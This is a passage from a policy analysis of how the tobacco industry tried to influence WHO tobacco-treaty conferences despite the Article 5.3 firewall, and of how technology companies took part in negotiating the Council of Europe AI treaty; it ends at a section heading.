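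The 29 observer organisations are medical bodies, health charities, research groups and campaigners, and none is a tobacco trade association. The rules have clearly affected who holds observer status. The review is a weaker check because it relies on organisations to report their own conflicts of interest, and the industry's front groups had hidden theirs. It is still stricter than the system at the climate talks, where an association never has to reapply.

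### Interpol's application

Interpol, the international police organisation, applied to become an observer in 2012. It was an obvious candidate because the parties were about to adopt the protocol on smuggling at their conference in Seoul, but Philip Morris International had promised Interpol €15 million.

Philip Morris stood to gain from Interpol's support, according to Tobacco Tactics' *INTERPOL*. Interpol agreed to promote access to Codentify, a system Philip Morris had developed for marking cigarette packs, while governments were negotiating a protocol that would require them to track packs. Tobacco Tactics is a project of the University of Bath's Tobacco Control Research Group, which is an accredited observer and a critic of the industry. But the article cites a 2012 British American Tobacco document that lists Interpol among the groups to target to "proactively shape regulation" of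 such systems.

The official transcript, WHO FCTC's *Verbatim records of plenary meetings* (2013), shows that Interpol came close to admission. The president had begun to announce that there were no objections when several delegations asked to speak. Uganda, speaking for the African region, said that Interpol had reported no collaboration with the industry when asked, but had since acknowledged to the secretariat that it had received the funding. Uganda admitted that this was hearsay and asked for a written explanation. Brazil, speaking for the Americas, had seen a press release but did not know whether Interpol had received the money.

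Australia, an Interpol member, said it would have opposed the organisation's tobacco funding deal if it had been given the chance. The European Union argued that no organisation with tobacco funding could be an observer. Oman asked why the secretariat had not raised the problem in its papers. The conference postponed its decision on Interpol's observer status and told the Bureau to question Interpol.

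Interpol described its safeguards in a letter of July 2013, and WHO FCTC attached an extract to the papers for the next conference, in Moscow in October 2014. The parties then rejected the application. Koddermann (2014), in an internal Philip Morris email that later leaked, reported that no party had spoken in Interpol's favour and that the objections mainly concerned Philip Morris's money and Article 5.3. Brazil's national commission for the treaty, Conicq (2014), gave the same reasons. Because the two accounts come from opposite sides, there is little doubt about why the application was rejected.

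Some published details of the case are wrong. Tobacco Reporter's *Interpol denied observer status at WHO anti-tobacco meeting in Seoul* (2012) treats the postponement as a refusal. Tobacco Tactics puts the donation at 25% of Interpol's annual budget of €60 million, but the €15 million covered three years, so it came to €5 million a year, or about 8% of the budget.

The case shows that the rule can apply to industry influence through a respectable third party. The president stressed that nobody questioned Interpol's integrity, but its funding was enough to keep it out. Applying the rule also depends heavily on what delegates happen to know. If Uganda and others had not heard about the money, the conference would probably have admitted Interpol within a minute.

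By rejecting Interpol, the parties gave up some expertise on smuggling, at least for a time. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which also works on cross-border crime, became an observer at the protocol's meetings in 2024. Interpol and Philip Morris did not renew their deal when it ended in 2015, though there is no evidence that the rejection was the reason.

The Moscow conference also turned down the World Farmers Organization. According to Koddermann, delegates feared it might be a "Trojan horse" for the industry and noted that it had no record of supporting tobacco control. This test was looser than the one for Interpol because a suspicion is much harder to disprove than a payment. The 2018 criteria are an improvement because they refer to funding, interests and affiliation.

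### What governments declare about their delegates

Rules on observers do not cover national delegations, so companies could also get into Codex and the climate talks by joining a delegation. The 2008 guidelines recommend that governments not include industry employees in their delegations, but the parties have found it hard to make this a condition of entry.

Before 2016, the conference barred national delegates with direct links to the industry. At the New Delhi conference that year, the parties disagreed about this practice and about whether a state's representatives should have to sign declarations of interest, and they took no decision. In WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018), the Bureau proposed a compromise in which delegates would declare whether they had worked for the industry in the previous five years or had received its support.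 This declaration would be compulsory for non-governmental organisations but voluntary for governments, which Devex's *At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry tactics* called a loophole.

The parties changed the proposal before adopting it. The final decision, quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*, requires every government to state that it has observed Article 5.3 in choosing its delegates and has "been mindful of" the recommendations against sending industry representatives.

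Governments must make this statement, but it discloses less than the climate talks' rule requires, because a government vouches for its whole delegation and does not have to name anyone's employer. A government could also be "mindful" of a recommendation and then ignore it. Before the 2025 conference, the campaign group Corporate Accountability (2025) was still urging delegates to vet their delegations and submit individual declarations.

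Even an honest declaration would not cover industry influence that comes through a delegate's home government. Koddermann counted 133 delegations registered for the Moscow conference; 17 included officials from agriculture ministries, and 11 included officials from industry or trade ministries. These officials may argue for tobacco farmers without any personal tie to a company.

### The public gallery

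Tobacco lobbyists who could not become observers could still try to attend as members of the public. In Moscow, Australia proposed requiring anyone who wanted a gallery seat to sign a declaration that they had no ties to the industry. Other delegations replied that nobody could check these declarations and asked for the whole public to leave. According to Koddermann, no party objected. Journalists could stay, although the 2012 conference had excluded them.

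Koddermann's email, written the same day, also summarised the afternoon session, which was held after the meeting had been closed to the public. Philip Morris therefore found out what had happened in the session, even though the closure kept lobbyists out of the room.

WHO FCTC's *Amendments to the Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2024) provides for live webcasts of full meetings unless the parties decide otherwise. A webcast lets the public follow a debate without giving lobbyists a chance to approach delegates in the room. But the webcasts do not cover the two committees where, according to Koddermann, the parties debate substantive issues.

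### The industry's legal objection

During the 2025 conference in Geneva, ITGA argued against these restrictions on legal grounds, citing a law firm's analysis. It argued that Article 5.3 applies to policymaking within countries and was never meant to decide who may attend international negotiations. It also said that Rule 32 of the conference's rules of procedure requires public sessions, and that the parties had ignored this rule since their fourth conference, in 2010. The association contrasted the closures with the start of the treaty negotiations, when tobacco companies and growers spoke at a public hearing.

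WHO FCTC's *Possible amendments to the Rules of Procedure* (2023) quotes Rule 32, which makes sessions public unless the conference decides to make them "open" or "restricted". Despite its name, an open session excludes the general public, but it admits governments, accredited observers and, in most cases, accredited journalists. ITGA's summary leaves out the rule's final instruction, which is to apply it "in accordance with Article 5.3".

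ITGA is right that Article 5.3 places a duty on governments and contains no rules for meetings. But the article refers to the parties' "public health policies" without limiting these to domestic decisions, and a government's position at the conference is arguably part of its policy. In any case, the parties have written Article 5.3 into their rules on admission and public sessions. They were free to do this whatever the article required, so ITGA's objection doesn't invalidate the current rules.

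The complaint about procedure is stronger. Sessions are public by default, and only the conference can change that. ITGA says that in 2012 someone simply announced the exclusion of the public, without giving a reason. If the conference made no decision, that closure would be hard to reconcile with the current rule. However, the parties amended their rules in 2014, 2016 and 2018, so the current wording cannot settle whether the earlier closures were lawful. The Moscow closure is easier to defend because the parties debated it and nobody objected. But Australia had offered its proposal as a stopgap until the conference could discuss changing the rules, which suggests that the old rules did not clearly cover the problem.

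Winning this point would give the growers a seat in the public gallery but not the right to speak, which they complained in Geneva that they lacked. They would need observer status to speak, and the company funding described in the 2000 inquiry would disqualify them if it continues. The parties could answer most of the procedural complaint and still keep the industry out by recording a decision each time they close a session and publishing a reason for each application they reject.

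## What happened when the tobacco firewall was tested

Philip Morris International had no seat at the treaty's Moscow conference in October 2014, but it had a large team working on the event. Reuters' *Inside Philip Morris’ campaign to subvert the global anti-smoking treaty* (2017) describes a "Coordinating Room" with space for 42 people. Chris Koddermann, who wrote the leaked email about the first day, led the operation. Reuters drew on thousands of pages of internal documents from 2009 to 2016, interviews with current and former employees, and reporting in 14 countries.

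### Lobbying from outside the conference

At the end of the week Koddermann congratulated a 33-person team on weakening or blocking several proposals. The clearest example was a proposal in an early draft that the parties support excluding tobacco from trade agreements. Tobacco companies use these agreements to challenge laws such as Australia's ban on logos on cigarette packs, and they would lose many of their legal arguments if tobacco were excluded. Koddermann called it "a tremendous outcome" that the adopted decision only reminded the parties of "the possibility to take into account their public health objectives" in trade negotiations.

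The change between drafts and the internal email are together fairly strong evidence, but Koddermann was praising his own team, and the documents do not explain how the team influenced the draft. Nuntavarn Vichit-Vadakan, a Thai delegate who chaired one of the committees, told Reuters that delegates genuinely disagreed, for instance over e-cigarettes, and that lobbying would not have determined the outcome.

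Reuters found a closer connection between Philip Morris and Vietnam's delegation. At the Moscow conference, Vietnam's delegates argued, as Philip Morris did, that higher taxes would increase smuggling and that the treaty should stay out of trade disputes. They also opposed uniform rules on companies' legal liability. As the conference ended, a Philip Morris executive reported on a "debrief lunch" with the delegation. But Vietnam has a state-owned tobacco industry, so its government may have held these views anyway. The treaty's parties weakened the trade text and delayed work on liability, but their tax guidelines included WHO's recommendation of a minimum 70% tax, which Philip Morris opposed.

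At the next conference, in New Delhi in 2016, the company worked from a hotel about an hour from the venue. A Reuters reporter saw a senior Vietnamese delegate leave the conference centre and get into a van carrying the company's Vietnam executive. The head of the treaty secretariat did not know about the New Delhi operation until Reuters described it.

Philip Morris replied that there was nothing improper about talking to governments. Andrew Cave, a director of corporate affairs, had earlier denied that the company ran a formal campaign aimed at the conferences. After New Delhi, he confirmed the meetings with Vietnamese delegates and said they complied with company procedures and Vietnamese law.

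The legal part of this reply is hard to dismiss, because Article 5.3 binds governments rather than companies, and only "in accordance with national law". Vietnam could therefore argue that any contact its own law allowed was permissible. But the test in the guidelines is whether contact is "strictly necessary" for regulating the industry, and it is hard to see how a private meeting during the conference met it.

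### Why finance and trade ministries are the weak point

Cave also confirmed that Philip Morris tries to persuade governments to change the make-up of their delegations. In a 2014 presentation, the company stated its aim to "move tobacco issues away" from health ministries. A former employee explained that finance ministries care more about tobacco tax revenue and less about health.

Delegations did change in this direction. Reuters analysed the lists of almost 3,500 delegates who attended the first seven conferences. In 2006 there were more than six health delegates for every finance delegate, but by 2016 there were just over three. Koddermann counted officials from outside the health ministry in 49 of the 133 delegations in Moscow, and reported that about one delegation in five included someone from a finance ministry or tax authority.

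This doesn't show that the lobbying caused the change. The parties adopted a protocol on smuggling in 2012 and guidelines on tobacco taxes in 2014, and governments had good reason to send people who understood customs and tax. Cave likewise said that a government would not turn to its health ministry to tackle smuggling.

Non-health ministries such as finance and trade are a weak point because the treaty needs their expertise but their main job is not public health. A finance official may see a meeting with a cigarette manufacturer as a normal conversation with a large taxpayer, and a trade official is used to hearing from exporters. In October 2025, before the Geneva conference, the treaty secretariat warned that the industry was pressing finance and trade ministries with misleading claims about jobs and revenue, and asked governments to educate their non-health ministries about Article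 5.3 (WHO FCTC, 2025).

Health ministries can be targets of lobbying too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the strategy doc Philip Morris never meant you to see* (2024) describes a Philip Morris plan to lobby Japan's finance and health ministries for lower taxes on Iqos, the company's heated-tobacco product.

The secretariat can do little about any of this. In 2017 it had 19 staff and a two-year budget of less than $460,000 for supporting Article 5.3, while Philip Morris had about 600 corporate affairs executives. In June 2016 the secretariat reported that implementation of 7 of the treaty's 16 main articles had not progressed since 2014, and it called the industry the most important barrier. That judgement comes from the office responsible for promoting the treaty, and a lack of money or political will could also explain the stalled progress.

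In 2014 Vietnam sent 13 delegates, at least four of them from finance-related ministries, including the delegation's leader. In late 2015 the head of the secretariat asked Vietnam's prime minister to keep tobacco industry employees out of the delegation, and warned that the country might otherwise be "unable to play a full part". The next year, six of Vietnam's 11 delegates came from health agencies, and one of them led the team. But it was this delegation's senior member who got into the van in New Delhi, so having more health officials did not end contact with the industry.

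### Proposals and results in Geneva

Representatives of 160 parties attended the treaty's eleventh conference, COP11, in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025.

| Subject | Proposal before the meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette filters | A ban on filtered cigarettes, as one of several options | An invitation to consider rules on product "components", without naming filters |
| Legal liability of companies | 30 recommendations from an expert group | An invitation to consider them in light of national law |
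| "Forward-looking" measures, such as ending sales to people born after a certain date | An invitation to consider adopting such measures | An invitation to note 16 voluntary measures and consider them |
| New nicotine products | Rival drafts from Brazil and Saint Kitts and Nevis | Postponed to 2027 |
| Contents of tobacco products | Practical help for governments instead of a new working group | Postponed to 2027 |

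Cigarette filters are a large source of plastic waste, and many smokers wrongly believe that they make cigarettes much safer. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, reported that a proposed filter ban failed to win delegates' support. But the official proposal, in WHO FCTC's *Protection of the environment and the health of persons* (2025), only listed a ban as something governments could consider, and the document contained no draft decision. Such decisions are not binding, so even a strong one would have left the ban to national governments.

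The wording did become weaker, however. At the previous conference, in 2024, the parties urged governments to consider options for regulating filters. The 2025 decision (WHO FCTC, 2025) only invites them to consider options for "product components".

The European Union's position changed between drafts. The Council of the European Union's *Proposed Union positions and Common positions* (2025) shows that on 7 October the European Commission proposed that the EU note the secretariat's conclusion that a filter ban would be "a significant step". The final version, the Council's *FCTC COP11 Union Positions and Common Positions* (2025), omits this and says that parties should consider such measures under their own laws. The Commission had also wanted to support the draft decision on forward-looking measures, but by 14 November the EU had no position on it and planned not to vote.

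Brussels Signal's *Divided EU will not take part in WHO tobacco control vote* (2025) names Germany, Greece, Sweden and several eastern European states as the more cautious members. They wanted to protect consumer choice and the income from tobacco farming and processing, and saw vapes as useful for reducing harm. In October, the president of the European tobacco growers' union called the forward-looking measures a "disaster", and Italian tobacco retailers asked their government to oppose decisions shaping Europe's position.

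These events are consistent with successful lobbying but do not establish it. Sweden, where many people use an oral tobacco called snus, had a national policy to defend. Brussels Signal's *EU softens tone on smoking products ahead of WHO COP11* (2025) describes an intermediate draft from late October as an attempt at wording that all 27 governments could accept. A text written for that purpose will usually become weaker whether or not companies are involved.

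The liability decision did reflect the EU's caution. The EU agreed to support the draft only if the final version said that parties could consider the recommendations "as appropriate" under their national laws. The adopted text in WHO FCTC (2025) contains very similar wording, so it is reasonable to credit the EU with the change, but no one has traced the condition to a company. The decision also asks the secretariat to study non-judicial ways of holding companies liable and invites WHO to develop tools for recovering costs from them, which the industry is unlikely to have wanted.

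Delegates spent many hours on new nicotine products without reaching consensus. Brazil's draft encouraged governments to take more measures against nicotine addiction. The draft from Saint Kitts and Nevis was closer to the industry's "harm reduction" argument that smokers face less danger if they switch to vapes or similar products. Filter's *“Ugly” COP11 Attacks THR, But Nations Avert Worst Damage* reports that North Macedonia asked for a clearer concept of harm reduction, while Albania, Gambia and Mozambique wanted regulation to follow the evidence. Filter's owner receives money indirectly from Philip Morris, so the magazine had an interest in presenting these governments as allies.

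The failure to agree was a smaller setback than it may appear. Sassmannshausen describes the debate as the first on this issue at one of the treaty's conferences, but WHO FCTC's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption* (2025) lists decisions from 2014 and 2016 that invited governments to consider banning or regulating e-cigarettes. The parties had not specifically discussed the treaty's duty to prevent nicotine addiction before. They had, however, already disputed product contents, and in 2024 they failed to agree on whether an expert group or a working group should finish the guidelines.

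### Documented contact and claims of interference

Several public health groups blamed the industry for the lack of progress. Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a New York health organisation, told Sassmannshausen that interference was at an "unprecedented level" and that the composition of delegations was "a bit out of control". Generation Without Tobacco's *COP11 outcome* (2025) says interference "largely explains" the EU's hesitation. It also lists liability as postponed, although the parties adopted a decision on it. *COP11 Synopsis* (2025), by the American anti-smoking group ASH, claims that the industry has infiltrated some governments but reports that all of ASH's priorities passed.

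There is better evidence of contact in some countries. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* cites a Honduran government webpage about a meeting with British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and a Philip Morris subsidiary. The foreign ministry convened the meeting "with the aim of coordinating the country's position at COP 11", and the government was to receive contributions from the private sector and then discuss them. This evidence is unusually direct because the government itself described the purpose. The meeting is also hard to reconcile with the guidelines' "strictly necessary" test. The next step would be to compare the companies' contributions with what Honduras said in Geneva, which the webpage does not do.

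Brazil had even more contact with the industry. Tobacco associations joined preparatory meetings in Brazil, including one held by the national commission for the treaty. During the conference they went to Geneva with Brazilian legislators, where they could not enter the sessions but met Brazil's ambassador to the UN several times. Yet Brazil proposed the stricter of the two drafts on nicotine products. If it had proposed a weak draft, campaigners would probably have cited the same meetings as proof that the industry was responsible.

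The draft from Saint Kitts and Nevis matched what the industry wanted, and the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control, a coalition of health groups, gave the country a mocking "Dirty Ashtray Award". But Saint Kitts and Nevis had already proposed a working group on harm reduction at the 2024 conference, so its position cannot have come from the 2025 lobbying campaigns.

### The costs of exclusion

GSTHR (2025), a briefing from a project that promotes harm reduction, argues in detail against the closed meetings. It points out that anyone could watch the first three conferences from the public gallery, whereas the public can now see little beyond the opening and closing sessions. To be accredited, journalists must declare that they have no ties to the industry. No group representing people who use vapes or similar products has observer status. The briefing contrasts this with the climate talks,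 which admit thousands of organisations, including business groups.

It also objects that governments with their own tobacco companies still take part. China's state company accounts for 46% of global cigarette sales, and Japan's government owns 37.5% of Japan Tobacco. The guidelines cover these companies too, but the conference cannot exclude a party for owning one, just as the climate talks cannot exclude oil-producing states.

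The project receives a grant from Global Action to End Smoking. The briefing calls this donor independent, but Tobacco Tactics says it still operates on money from Philip Morris. The funding is a good reason to check the briefing's claims, but its description of the meetings is mostly accurate. It wrongly suggests that there are no transcripts. The treaty's website publishes full records of the plenary meetings (WHO FCTC, *Eleventh Session of the Conference of the Parties*, 2025), though most of the detailed bargaining takes place in committees.

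Global Alliance for Tobacco Control (2025) replies that the industry's conflict of interest is "irreconcilable", so it cannot be a stakeholder in health policy. The alliance says it does not object to independent research on nicotine products. The harm-reduction briefing questions the alliance's funding, noting that two founding members have long received money from the philanthropist Michael Bloomberg, who has committed $1.6 billion to tobacco control since 2005. This is a different kind of conflict, since Bloomberg's charity does not profit from selling an alternative to cigarettes. But a donor with strong views on vaping can still affect which groups can afford to attend.

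The alliance's reply justifies excluding companies and the groups they fund. It is less persuasive as a reason for excluding consumers without such funding, who can be hard to tell apart from industry-funded groups. The World Vapers' Alliance is a fairly easy case, because a group that has received tobacco money set it up and funds it. The Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates (CAPHRA) is harder to classify. It says it is unfunded and has never had an industry affiliation. In Tobacco Reporter's *CAPHRA Says WHO Allowing Prohibitionists to Dominate Agenda*, its coordinator complains that harm reduction advocates are wrongly portrayed as industry-aligned. But CAPHRA's co-founder also wrote a paper for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an industry-aligned group that held a rival event in Geneva. Someone could reasonably call this an industry affiliation, or simply two groups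 working together because they agree.

Unexplained decisions make such disputes worse. In Geneva the conference rejected the seven applicants the Bureau had advised against, including a Bolivian consumer organisation and the Turkish Green Crescent Society, which works against addiction. WHO FCTC's *Pedido de status de observador da Conferência das Partes* (2025), the Portuguese version of the decision, gives no reasons, so an organisation that was rejected only because it works in one country may be suspected of taking tobacco money.

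Harm-reduction groups were excluded, but governments made their argument in the debate. New Zealand, for example, encourages smokers to switch to vaping and could describe the results from its own experience. The EU's final position called for more "commercially independent research" on new products. This suggests that delegations lacked some information, but a company that sells the products would be a poor source for it.

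Closed committees also make it harder to see how governments behave. Sassmannshausen's report does not name the delegations that opposed a filter ban. To compare Vietnam's statements with Philip Morris's positions, Reuters relied on notes taken by tobacco-control groups with observer status. A delegation can more easily avoid criticism for repeating a company's arguments when the public cannot hear it. Extending the webcasts to the committees would help solve this problem.

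### Protection or displacement

The firewall kept companies from speaking at the conferences or working openly in drafting groups, but there is much less evidence about how it affected the texts. The 2014 tax guidelines and the 2025 liability decision went against the industry's wishes. Both might have been weaker if tobacco companies had taken part, but the parties had already chosen to join a treaty against smoking and may have adopted much the same texts without the firewall.

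Tobacco companies used delegates from developing countries in the 1980s and early 1990s, long before the treaty existed, according to WHO's inquiry in 2000. Their later lobbying of delegations therefore does not by itself show that the firewall displaced influence. The firewall left this older route open and may have made it more valuable. That would explain why Philip Morris worked to change who sat on delegations, but the company would have had reasons to do this in any case.

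Researchers could test the effect by following individual governments through several conferences, recording when finance or trade officials joined or took over a delegation and whether its position on the same subject then moved towards the industry's. They would compare these governments with others that had similar tobacco farming and state-owned companies but did not change their delegations. If both groups' positions moved the same way, the new delegates probably made little difference. Vietnam would be a useful case because health officials took the lead again in 2016, so its positions should have moved back if the make-up of the delegation mattered.

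The EU could provide a second test. If each member state published the changes it requested in October 2025 and a record of its meetings with tobacco companies, researchers could check whether the request to remove the sentence on filters came from a government that companies had recently lobbied. They would also need to know whether that government held the same view before the meetings.

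## Technology companies in the Council of Europe AI treaty talks

Governments wrote much of the first binding international treaty on AI in closed meetings. They excluded every organisation that could not itself join the treaty, so neither technology companies nor the industry's critics could help draft the text under their own names. Nobody designed this rule to deal with conflicts of interest, whereas the parties to the tobacco treaty close meetings to keep the tobacco industry out.

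### The treaty and its negotiators

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which countries outside Europe can also join. Governments that join must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty sets out broad principles, such as transparency, privacy and reliability, and does not prescribe technical tests. It addresses AI safety mainly through a duty to assess and reduce risks.

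A preparatory committee worked on the idea of a treaty from 2019 to 2021. Companies, academics and civil society groups could submit text to the committee and join its working groups. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that most respondents to the committee's 2021 consultation supported a binding treaty, but some, particularly from the private sector and technical communities, warned that rigid rules might stifle innovation. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence then negotiated the treaty at ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024.

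All 46 Council of Europe member states had a vote on the committee that negotiated the treaty, and the European Commission negotiated on behalf of the EU's 27 members. Five observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States) and six other countries (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay) took part without a vote. By the Council of Europe's count, 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part.

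Hoxtell names Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica, the engineers' association IEEE and the International Chamber of Commerce among the private participants. *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Penninckx, 2024), a set of slides for a workshop with technology companies, adds Apple, Google, Intel and trade associations such as DigitalEurope. Companies could therefore attend in their own name, which the UN climate talks do not allow. The slides list 24 "partner digital companies", but some of these are not companies, and the slides name only about 50 of the 68 observers, so they are not a good basis for calculating industry's share. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

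### A drafting group for states only

In January 2023 the committee decided to keep non-state observers out of the group that would draft the treaty. Four civil society organisations, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), protested, and civil society groups asked to be allowed at least to watch, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The drafting group's documents were also confidential.

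Officials gave Hoxtell three reasons for the rule: the committee had an ambitious timetable and a smaller group would work faster; governments would speak more candidly among themselves; and leaks of their positions had complicated the talks. The Commission had at first favoured a more open process but gave way to the United States, the United Kingdom and some EU member states.

The dispute reached the news despite the rule, and by January 2024 Euractiv was reporting that the EU was preparing to resist an exemption for private companies. The process was also partly public, since the committee published drafts in February, July and December 2023. Observers could comment on drafts and speak at the full meetings.

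Observers had little time to prepare comments, and civil society groups often repeated their written points aloud so that the committee would notice them. Confidentiality caused problems for industry too. The private-sector representative whom Hoxtell interviewed said that observers could not consult their own members about documents from the drafting group. This is especially difficult for a body like the International Chamber of Commerce, which has to find a position many companies can accept.

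Even the Council of Europe's own parliamentarians could not attend the drafting sessions for its AI treaty. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, describes attending only the full meetings that followed them. The drafting group settled the most disputed question, whether the treaty should cover private companies, at the very end, which left the other participants no time for meaningful analysis or debate. Observers' right to comment was therefore least useful on this clause, the one most important to technology companies.

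Hoxtell concludes that the closure also went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society. A government that wants to limit industry's influence could avoid this problem by separating commercial observers from public-interest ones. The officials' reasons for the closure did not justify this distinction, since charities can leak documents as easily as companies can.

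### Whether to cover private companies

The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only on the public use of AI, including use by companies working for public agencies, which American policy already covered. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported this position. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies as well, arguing that their AI systems could threaten human rights just as a government's could.

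The United States proposed an "opt-in" approach, in which the treaty would cover private companies only if a government chose to include them, while the EU proposed an "opt-out" approach, which would cover them unless a government exempted them. The December 2023 draft still contained an option that covered public and private bodies equally, which Ævarsdóttir supported.

| Approach | Starting point for private companies | Choice left to each party |
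|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Covered | None |
| Opt-out | Covered | Exempt them |
| Opt-in | Not covered, unless they work for public authorities | Include them |
| Adopted text | The party must address the risks they create | Apply the treaty's obligations to them, or take other measures |

By early 2024 the talks had reached a stalemate. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin, reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The note describes all five as observers, but the UK is a member of the Council of Europe and had a vote.

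The United States therefore had at least one ally that could formally object. Its greater advantage was that other governments wanted it to join. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members, along with the Commission, thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. The concession the United States wanted in return for its signature would also change little for them at home, because the EU was about to adopt its own AI Act, which would regulate companies whatever the treaty required.

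The other governments wanted the United States to take part, but they did not accept all its demands. The United States also wanted the treaty to cover the use of AI for national security, partly to make it harder for governments that abuse human rights to join. EU member states regard national security as their own responsibility and had not authorised the Commission to negotiate on it. The United States gave way, and the treaty excludes the subject. A participant without a vote could thus win a major concession only from governments that were still willing to bargain over it.

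The committee approved the draft unanimously on 14 March 2024. Hoxtell sees the result on private companies as a victory for the opt-in approach and a sign of significant American influence. Hoxtell is broadly right about who conceded most, but the adopted wording requires more of governments than a simple opt-in would.

### The choice in Article 3

Article 3 deals with public and private bodies in separate paragraphs. The first requires each party to apply the treaty to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf" (Council of the European Union, 2024). If a tax office hires a company to run a system that selects people for audits, the treaty covers the company's work on that system.

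The second paragraph covers everything else that private companies do with AI. A party "shall address" the resulting risks and impacts in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It must also submit a declaration explaining how it will do so, either by applying the treaty's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

Those chapters contain most of the protections that a person affected by AI could use, including principles on discrimination and privacy, a right to complain, notice that one is dealing with a machine, and risk assessment. If a bank used AI to decide who gets a loan, a government that chose to apply the chapters would have to ensure that customers had access to these protections. A government that chose other measures would still have to address the risks, but the treaty does not specify how.

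The draft explanatory report, an official guide to the text that Ævarsdóttir quotes, limits this freedom a little. It says that a government must not only acknowledge the risks but also adopt or maintain suitable legislative, administrative or other measures. The word "maintain" suggests that existing law could sometimes be enough. Governments may change their declarations at any time, and the drafters expected those that chose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation evolved. Each party must also report on what it has done about private companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically.

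The treaty therefore does not exclude the private sector altogether, as Hoxtell's report sometimes suggests it does, but the parties do not have to apply the same obligations to the public and private sectors. Penninckx was thus also misleading when he told technology companies in his slides that it "applies to both public and private sectors". Ævarsdóttir calls the system "à la carte" and regrets the uncertainty it creates.

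The treaty also excludes research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and this exclusion may matter more to AI developers. Civil society groups had wanted firm obligations for research and development, but governments feared these would hold back innovation. Much of what a developer does before releasing a model could therefore fall outside the treaty, even in a country that applies it to private companies.

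### Why companies said so little

The treaty's final form suited technology companies, but they played a small part in the public negotiations. Hoxtell reports that the companies realised early that they would object to little in the treaty. They wanted it to be consistent with the EU's AI Act and with the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. They also asked for a clear, narrow definition of AI and for responsibilities based on each company's role in making or using a system. Most governments already held similar views.

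The companies also had little at stake. American companies did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them, and European companies would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Hoxtell says that private-sector attendance at the full meetings "dropped considerably" after the committee released its consolidated draft in July 2023.

This last finding appears in a footnote without any figures. The committee has published its participant lists, so researchers could check the finding. They should also count civil society groups, since a similar fall among those groups would suggest that everyone had come to see the full meetings as less useful. The closure of the drafting group came six months before the July draft, so it doesn't explain the timing by itself. The International Chamber of Commerce still submitted written comments on the draft in 2023, so industry did not stop commenting altogether.

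Companies may have said little because they knew they had little influence, or because they had influence and did not need to use it. It is hard to tell which. The best test would be a dispute in which companies wanted something that most governments opposed, but Hoxtell does not report one.

The definition of AI shows how hard it is to tell whether companies influenced the text. They asked for a definition in line with the OECD's, and Article 2 uses the OECD's. But the drafters had their own reason to use it, which was to avoid competing definitions around the world, and many of the negotiating governments had helped write it. It is also unclear whether companies got the narrow definition they wanted, since the text covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions.

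The clause on private companies is also weak evidence of lobbying. It was worth more to industry than the definition, but the requests Hoxtell attributes to companies do not include a general exemption. Full coverage was still an option in December 2023, months after companies' attendance had reportedly fallen. If they were seriously worried about it, they had good reason to come back. They may have trusted the United States to hold firm, cared little about the outcome, or made their case elsewhere.

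Hoxtell's explanation, that companies had no need to say more, rests mainly on interviews with a government negotiator, a member of the committee's Bureau and one industry representative. They gave similar accounts despite their different roles, which supports the explanation, but each had some reason to prefer it. A company, in particular, gains little from telling a researcher that it obtained an exemption from a human rights treaty.

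Companies could also have worked through their home governments before the talks reached this stage. Hoxtell attributes the American position to domestic law and politics. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and President Biden's administration could do little more than direct federal agencies. Negotiators did not want to make commitments they had no power to carry out at home. These constraints are enough to explain the position even if no company lobbied over the treaty. Hoxtell's study does not show whether companies had influenced the domestic policy behind that position, because it does not examine their contacts with officials in Washington or Brussels.

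The US State Department's records could help settle whether industry influenced the American position. The case for influence would be strong if an early version covered private companies and officials removed them after meeting technology firms. It would be much weaker if the position already excluded private companies before any such meeting. Records of this kind sometimes become public, as when Greenpeace obtained State Department talking points about the Global Climate Coalition.

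Until late in the talks, the European Commission argued that the treaty should cover companies. If companies lobbied it for an exemption, they did not change its opening position. Researchers might learn more by studying the EU governments that prioritized wide membership in the treaty. They would need to know whom those governments met before accepting the compromise, and whether the governments had held the same view earlier.

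Civil society groups publicly tried to influence the same governments. Ævarsdóttir describes their letters to the EU's delegation and to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. In the letter to Blinken, they argued that if the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. The United States did not take this advice. The groups wanted attention, so their letters are easy to find, but a company that lobbies a ministry usually has no reason to publish what it said.

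The better supported of the two explanations is that companies saw little need to intervene in Strasbourg, where the Council of Europe is based. They may still have had a great deal of influence over the governments that spoke there, or none. In either case, the closed drafting group made no visible difference to the companies' position, because the governments inside it were already arguing for much of what companies wanted.

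### What civil society won and lost

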